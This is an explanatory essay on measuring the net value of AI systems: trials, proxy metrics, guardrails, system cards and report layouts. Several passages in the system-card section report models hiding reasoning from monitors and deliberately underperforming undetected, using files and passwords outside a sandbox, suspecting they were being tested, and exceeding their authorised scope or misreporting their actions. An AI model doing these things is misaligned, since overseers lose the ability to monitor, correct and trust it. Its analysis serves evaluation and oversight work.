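A more ambitious method is to give the system to some people and not others, then compare their outcomes. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets it, so large groups should otherwise be similar on average. The 2025 trial in which experienced developers got less done with AI tools is an example. Nobody has to estimate the value of correct code, clear explanations and quick replies separately, because all of them affect how much work gets done.

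However, a trial still requires exchange rates, because most systems affect more than one outcome. If a tutoring assistant raises test scores by 3 points and lowers the time pupils spend reading by 10 minutes a day, a school has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. This is easier than weighing benchmark scores because parents and teachers know what both outcomes mean.

Companies with many users run similar experiments online, often for one or two weeks. Before starting, they usually choose an *overall evaluation criterion*, which is the measure or weighted combination of measures they will use to judge whether a change is good. They also choose *guardrail measures*, such as complaints or crashes, which must not get much worse.

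The same change can look good or bad depending on what is measured. A fault in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once made search results worse, but searches and revenue both rose because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Suppose a person normally visits a search engine 4 times a week and searches twice per visit, making 8 searches. With worse results, she needs 2.5 searches per visit and makes 10. If after a month she gets annoyed and visits only 3 times a week, the total falls to 7.5. A company that counted searches would approve the change in the first week. Fewer searches per visit and more visits over time would be a better sign that people find what they need.

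Companies can also misread guardrails by assuming that a change is safe if the harm it causes isn't statistically significant. Suppose a company will accept a rise in complaints of at most 0.2 percentage points, and an experiment finds a rise of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +0.4. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of twice the limit. To show that the change stays within the limit, the company would need enough users in the experiment to bring the whole interval below 0.2.

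### Checking early results against later ones

The most important outcomes often appear too late, or vary too much, for a two-week experiment to measure. Companies therefore use early signs as proxies, but a proxy may move in the opposite direction from the outcome. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google chose and tested proxies for a large recommendation system, where they wanted to increase the number of daily active users.

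They used about 300 past experiments, each lasting 30 days, to test 70 possible early measures. For each measure, they checked how often it detected a statistically significant change and how closely its early change agreed with the change in daily users during the last seven days. Measures that did better on one of these tests tended to do worse on the other. The early number of daily users agreed best with the later number but was the least likely to detect a significant change.

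Zito and colleagues combined several measures into a weighted average, looking for weights that could not be improved on one of two tests without doing worse on the other. They then tested the chosen proxy on more than 500 new experiments over the next six months. It detected changes 8.5 times as often as the early number of daily users did. When there was a significant long-term effect, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early number of daily users, and never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. In other analyses, it did so in less than 1% of experiments.

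Testing a proxy on new experiments gives much better evidence than fitting it to old ones. Still, the proxy missed 28% of the significant long-term effects. The test of direction also covers only experiments where the long-term effect was clear. In the other experiments, daily users rose on average when the proxy had risen, but an average doesn't show that each decision was right.

The method also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. This becomes less likely once teams start designing changes to raise the proxy, the problem Goodhart's law describes. Zito and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights every five or six months. They also recommend a long-term *holdback*, a group of users who receive none of the changes approved using the proxy. If the proxy rises with every change but users who received the changes are no more active than the holdback group after a year, the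 proxy no longer predicts long-term activity.

A holdback can't show whether daily active users was the right goal. Thirty days is a short time to see lasting effects, and people may use a service every day out of habit while getting little from it. For an assistant meant to teach, an evaluator would have to check early signs against what pupils can do alone months later, because those signs may predict daily use very well without predicting learning.

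### Harm to people outside the trial

An experiment that compares users with non-users can miss harm to people other than the users, and may even count that harm as a benefit. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 job interviews, and an experimenter gives half of them an assistant that improves their applications. The assisted group gets 60 interviews and the other group gets 40. The trial seems to show a gain of 20 interviews per 100 people. But the total is still 100, and the assisted group's 10 extra interviews came from the other group. If everyone used the assistant, each group would get 50 again, and employers would have longer applications to read.

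An evaluator can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or companies to use the system or go without it, and measuring outcomes for everyone there. The study needs many towns or companies, because two towns give only one comparison, even if 10,000 people live in them. This method also misses effects that spread further, such as false information that people read in other countries. The evaluator has to estimate those harms separately and subtract them, and that estimate will be less certain than the rest of the calculation.

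### Rare disasters and fixed limits

Trials are also poor at detecting rare but very serious harm. If 10,000 people use an assistant and none suffers a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Suppose the assistant gives each user 1 unit of benefit, and a disaster does 100,000 units of harm and happens to one user in 50,000. The expected harm is 2 units per user, so the assistant does more harm than good. But there is an 82% chance that no disaster would occur in a trial with 10,000 users, and the measured benefit would then be 1 unit per user.

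A developer can look for such failures by creating situations where they are likely. If a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of simulated emergencies, and one user in 10,000 has such an emergency, the estimated rate is 1 in 50,000 users. This method needs far fewer conversations than a trial would, but both the 20% and the one in 10,000 may be wrong. The simulated emergencies may be easier or harder than real ones, and they leave out any danger the developer hasn't thought of.

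Because such estimates are uncertain, many people would rather set a limit that applies however large the gains are. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal-work test created by Harvey, a legal software company. A document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (an important invented claim), even if it meets every other requirement.

Fixed limits are harder to game than averages, because a developer can't make up for a serious failure by improving something else. But they still involve a value judgement. In the legal test, someone has to decide which inventions are material. And a limit of zero failures would rule out almost any system if the test were long enough, so evaluators usually have to choose a failure rate they will tolerate.

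When a model's true failure rate is close to a fixed limit, whether it passes depends heavily on luck. Suppose a model may fail at most 5 of 500 simulated emergencies, a limit of 1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.9% would be rejected about 30% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.1% would pass about half the time. If the second model is also much more useful in ordinary conversations, rejecting it over such a small difference may do more harm than good. Fixed limits make the most sense when the harm from a failure far outweighs any plausible benefit and the test is large enough to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

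## How can an evaluation report keep single functions and net value apart?

Developers of leading AI models usually accompany a major release with a *system card* describing how they tested the model and what they found. Recent cards report many functions separately. They also include broader claims, such as that a model is better aligned than the last one or poses a low risk, but it is often harder to see how the developer reached these conclusions.

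### Recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one function at a time. The functions include responding safely to harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, protecting teenagers, and resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with known jailbreaks.

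The card lists losses as well as gains. Astra did slightly worse than Sol on image requests involving hate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The opening overview describes a more important loss. People and programs that monitor the reasoning Astra writes down before acting may miss more, because Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

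OpenAI claims a *Pareto improvement* in two functions, meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and is more helpful with legitimate ones. This claim doesn't require weighing one function against the other, because neither got worse. It doesn't extend to the whole model, because Astra became harder to monitor.

Whether that loss outweighs the gains depends on the size of each. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks and monitors miss 10% of these cases. If a new model misbehaves in 5 of 10,000 tasks and monitors miss 20%, one case goes undetected with either model. The overview doesn't combine the two findings in this way. If the flags come from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a model that reveals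 less will also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI found the evasion mostly in tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary tasks may be small.

A reader can't calculate the harm Astra does in ordinary use from the card's main safety tests either. OpenAI built them from difficult cases and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. On September 22, after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. A dated list of changes at the top of the card records the revision.

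Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports an overall risk judgement by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Readers can at least examine this argument, but a model can be less capable overall and still be better at one dangerous function, so the comparison has to hold for each function that could cause serious harm.

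A risk rating can also get worse while a related score improves. Anthropic tested later models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or passwords outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from the 5.2 models "low", up from "very low" for Fable 5.

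There are reasonable explanations for this. In its September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, the 5.2 models also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. But readers would need to know how much each piece of evidence counted. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating and thinks most of Anthropic's risk decisions are good. He objects that the company collects a lot of data and then relies on an overall impression, without saying what result would have crossed a threshold.

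Poor performance on one or two functions can be enough to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. OpenAI evidently treated these functions as requirements that gains elsewhere could not offset.

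### Existing reporting schemes

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which a Stanford University group introduced in 2022, is one of several proposed ways to report more than one score. On each of 16 core tasks, it measures up to seven things: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A reader can see when a model has become more accurate but less fair on the same task, and must then decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

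In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues urged developers to break down their results by type of test case and publish the result for every item. This helps buyers whose work differs from the test. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test in which two-thirds of the questions are short and the rest are long. From the item-level results, a company can see that the model gets 95% of the short questions right and 50% of the long ones. If 80% of the company's own questions are long, it should expect the model to get about 59% of them all right, assuming that they are otherwise similar to the test questions.

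*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects published results and stores each score with the benchmark version, section and metric it refers to. For example, the tool identifies "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. For each result, it also shows whether the test settings are public, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree.

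The tool tags figures such as HELM's mean score as summary scores and leaves them out when it averages results. Otherwise some tests could count twice. Suppose a model scores 90, 50 and 40 on three tests, and a leaderboard also lists 70, the mean of the first two. The three tests average 60, but averaging all four numbers gives 62.5.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the scores came from only one party. Several organisations had published the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be noise, because the threshold ignores chance variation. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each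 of 100 questions right, two runs will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. The missing settings are a more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell noise from a difference in method.

The tool doesn't estimate what a score is worth to anyone, and a fully documented test can still be a bad one. Other schemes come closer to net value by also measuring costs and results for different groups of people. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, argue that public bodies need at least cost and fairness alongside an agent's success rate. For example, an agent that handles 90% of benefit claims correctly overall might get 93% right for most claimants but only 60% right for a minority who make up 9% of claimants. Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model, with expert checks, to review 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks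 and found none that met all their criteria, which also included realistic public-sector tasks.

Developers already report cost when it favours them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two figures together are more useful to a buyer than the score gain alone.

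Two specialised schemes state how they combine their measures. *MERCI Cards* (2026) lists nine dimensions of a statistical analysis separately, such as whether the model's answer covers the limits of the data, and adds a composite score that includes cost and response time. Comparing statistical methods counts five times as much as any other dimension in the composite, but readers can change the weights. *Seclens* (2026), a test of how well models find security flaws in software, calculates a separate composite for each professional role, because people in different roles need different things from a model.

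### A layout with five parts

The following layout combines these schemes and is not an established standard. It separates measurements from judgements about their value, so a reader can accept the measurements and reject the judgements.

A report would begin by giving each function's old and new scores, the uncertainty of the change, and which direction is better. If a score can be too high, the evaluator gives a target range instead of a direction, because readers will otherwise take every increase as a gain. Publishing both scores makes it harder to mislead readers with a percentage. For example, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known security flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator could describe this difference as a rise of 8.3 points, a 10% improvement, or a 44% fall in missed flaws.

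The report next covers the protected functions, which should not have got worse. The evaluator names them before testing, sets the largest acceptable loss, and counts the items gained and lost, since an unchanged total can hide new failures.

The third part gives results at several settings, such as different levels of caution or amounts of reasoning, and should report benefits and harms at the same settings. In an August 2026 card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense for its own purpose, but the two results don't describe the same product. Suppose a model solves 50% of hard tasks and gives unsafe answers 1% of the time at the lowest setting, but solves 80% and gives unsafe answers 3% of the time at the highest. The card would show 80% solved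 and 1% unsafe, although no user gets both rates at the same setting.

The fourth part is evidence from use, which covers what happened to the people involved over a stated period, compared with what would otherwise have happened. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases are closer to real use than invented prompts, but they include only the failures that users noticed and reported.

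The last part is the net estimate, with its exchange rates, the groups it covers and the *break-even points* at which the preferred version changes. An evaluator who lacks the evidence for an estimate should write "no net estimate" and name what is missing, because a blank would encourage readers to judge the system by its largest gain. The evaluator could borrow terms from Reynolds, who examined why separate studies may not form a chain. Reynolds marks each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved and states the limits of that verdict, instead of giving the whole argument one credibility score.

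### The customer-service assistant

In the earlier example of 1,000 customer requests, the new assistant resolved 660 and the old one 600, while wrong answers rose from 50 to 90. Suppose the company tested both on the same requests. Of the 660 that the new assistant resolved, the old one had resolved 585, answered 15 wrongly and passed 60 to staff. The new assistant wrongly answered the other 15 requests that the old one had resolved.

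Suppose also that the company had named two protected functions before the test. It would accept losing at most 5% of the requests that the old assistant resolved, and missing at most 1% of the fraud reports that should go to staff. The main part of the report could then look like this:

| Entry | Old | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved (higher is better) | 60% | 66% | Up 6 points (95% interval 4.2 to 7.8) |
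| Wrong answers (lower is better) | 5% | 9% | Up 4 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.6) |
| Requests the old assistant resolved | 600 | 585 | 2.5% lost, within the limit |
| Fraud reports passed to staff | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Unresolved, too few cases |
| Evidence from use | – | – | None yet, first review after three months |
| Net value to the company | – | – | +20 if a wrong answer costs 1, 0 if it costs 1.5, −20 if it costs 2 |
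| Net value to customers | – | – | No net estimate |

A system that handles all 20 fraud reports correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. The company would need about 300 reports without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, so it should write more test cases before relying on this result. The review comes after three months because only half of the wrong answers come to light in the first month.

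The net value, measured in resolved requests, is 60 − 40c, where c is the cost of a wrong answer. If each handover to staff also costs the company h, the break-even value of c rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2.5h. There is no net estimate for customers because the company hasn't found out how they weigh a quick answer that may be wrong against a slower one from a person.

With only 1,000 requests, the net value is also uncertain. At a cost of 2, the 95% interval around −20 runs from −63 to +23. At a cost of 1, the interval around +20 runs from −9 to +49. The break-even point of 1.5 could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.9. If a test with 10,000 requests found the same rates, the interval at a cost of 2 would run from −34 to −6 per 1,000 requests, and the company could be fairly confident that the new assistant was worse at that cost.

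The company can also change how confident the new assistant must be before it answers. Suppose it tries four settings and compares each with the old assistant:

| Confidence required | Resolved | Wrong | Handed to staff | Net value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Net value if a wrong answer costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 610 | 45 | 345 | +15 | +20 |
| Medium | 640 | 65 | 295 | +25 | +10 |
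| As first tested | 660 | 90 | 250 | +20 | −20 |
| Low | 670 | 140 | 190 | −20 | −110 |

The setting the company first tested is the best of the four only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between 0.2 and 0.8. At a penalty of 1, the medium setting is better, and at a penalty of 2, the high one is. At the high setting, the new assistant resolves 10 more requests than the old one and gives 5 fewer wrong answers, although these differences could be due to chance. A report on the first setting alone would have suggested that the company had to choose between the old assistant and a riskier new one.

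An acceptable headline would be "The new assistant resolves 66% of test requests, up from 60%, but answers 9% wrongly, up from 5%. Whether the company gains depends on the cost of a wrong answer." The headline "The new assistant is 10% better for customers" would not be acceptable, because the 10% is the relative rise in resolved requests and nobody has estimated the net value to customers.

### Scores that guide and scores that certify

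The evidence a report needs also depends on the decision it supports. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes using a score to guide development from using it to certify that a system is ready. A developer choosing which of two versions to keep working on mainly needs the score to rank them correctly. A hospital or regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs the level of the score to show whether the system is good enough, because even the best available system can fall short.

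A test can rank models reliably even when their exact scores are unreliable. Koyejo cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Suppose two models score 92% and 88% on an old test, and 80% and 75% on a new one. A developer would choose the first model on either test, but a regulator who required 85% would approve both models on the old test and neither on the new one.

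Model rankings can change if some developers train specifically for a test, if models learn to exploit its scoring, or if the best models all score near the maximum, and Koyejo doesn't claim that rankings always hold. Recht and colleagues compared two tests of the same function, so their result gives no reason to expect that ranking systems by one function will rank them correctly by net value. A score can therefore help developers improve one function and still lead them to a less valuable system.

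The two uses of a score also differ in who is affected by a mistake. A developer who misreads a score during development usually wastes some of its own time and computing power. When a system passes a final test it should have failed, the harm often falls on users and others who had no part in the testing. A company can reduce this risk by trying the system on a small scale first. Koyejo points out that regulators have less room to do so, because they often must act on standard evidence before release or respond after harm occurs. Developers also have an incentive to train for whatever test a regulator writes into a rule.

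Developers can supply most of the first three parts of the layout. They have the old and new models, can run them on the same items, and know which settings a customer can change. They don't know how often each kind of request arrives at a particular company, how well its staff catch mistakes, or how much harm a mistake does there. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, can measure these things but can't see how the developer trained the model. Reynolds draws the same division, arguing that no single party observes every step from the model to its consequences.

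He illustrates this with a hypothetical group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want a system to draft research memos. They would have to test the exact combination of model, legal database, instructions and review procedure they plan to use, and count the serious defects left after a lawyer has checked each memo, which the developer's benchmark score doesn't measure. Their result may no longer hold after the developer updates the model, so they need to know about updates and agree in advance on what will trigger a new test.

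Neither the developer nor the deployer can supply everything a net estimate needs. A deployer can measure its own costs, but someone has to ask customers about theirs, and harm to people outside both organisations may need an independent study. For a general-purpose model with millions of different uses, a developer would usually be right to publish the first three parts and leave the net estimate to others. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in narrow, regulated fields such as aviation and medical devices. There is no general certificate yet for open-ended AI systems.

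### Objections to detailed reports

Detailed reports take a lot of work to produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs roughly 2,300 test cases for each version of the model. Comparing two versions on ten protected functions would then take about 46,000 runs, and more if people have to judge the results. This is a good reason to protect only a few functions and to accept rougher estimates where failures do little harm. Evaluators can also automate part of the paperwork, although automation can't supply results for tests that haven't been run. Reuel and colleagues extract information that is already public, because documentation that evaluators have to fill in by hand has rarely caught on.

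Evaluators can also choose the functions that make their system look good. This is harder if they name the protected functions in advance, because readers can then check whether each one appears in the final report. Naming them in advance is not yet common. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, the field for a link to an advance plan was empty for every benchmark.

Leaving out a poor result can raise a model's composite score. *Seclens* calculates its composite as a weighted average of the dimensions that have data. With weights of 40, 20 and 20, a model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 gets 72.5 out of 100. If the third dimension has no data, the composite rises to 86.7. This does little harm when the same dimension is missing for every model, for example because the test gives none of them any tools. But if developers submitted their own results, they could raise their composites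 by leaving out their worst dimension. A report can prevent this by marking a missing protected function as unresolved and withholding the composite.

A developer that registers its protected functions in advance can still choose ones that are easy to protect. Customers, regulators or independent researchers could propose some of the functions, and others could come from past failures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. The list will still miss failures that nobody has thought of, so evaluators also need open-ended testing by people who are free to report anything that seems wrong.

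Another objection is that a net estimate looks more precise than it is. A figure of −20 looks like a measurement, although it depends on someone's guess that a wrong answer counts as −2. Publishing the break-even point avoids that guess and lets readers compare that point with their own estimates of the harm a wrong answer does. The break-even point is uncertain too, so the evaluator should give its range. If the range is as wide as 0.8 to 2.9, many readers will learn only that the test was too small to settle the question for them, but that is better than acting on the sign of an unreliable number.

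Confidentiality is a stronger objection to item-level results. Developers can train on published test questions, and customers' requests may contain private information. The evaluator can keep the text secret and publish each item's outcome under a code number, so others can still count the items gained and lost. However, secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI engineers could identify broken tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. An independent auditor with access to the private items can do some of this checking, but readers then have to trust the auditor.

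Many readers want one number. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail, so the tool opens with a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, with the details available on request. A short summary doesn't have to be a single score. A buyer who has to rank many systems can reasonably use a composite score for a stated role to narrow the list, provided they check the protected functions before choosing. An online report could also let readers enter how much harm a wrong answer would do and calculate the net value from that.
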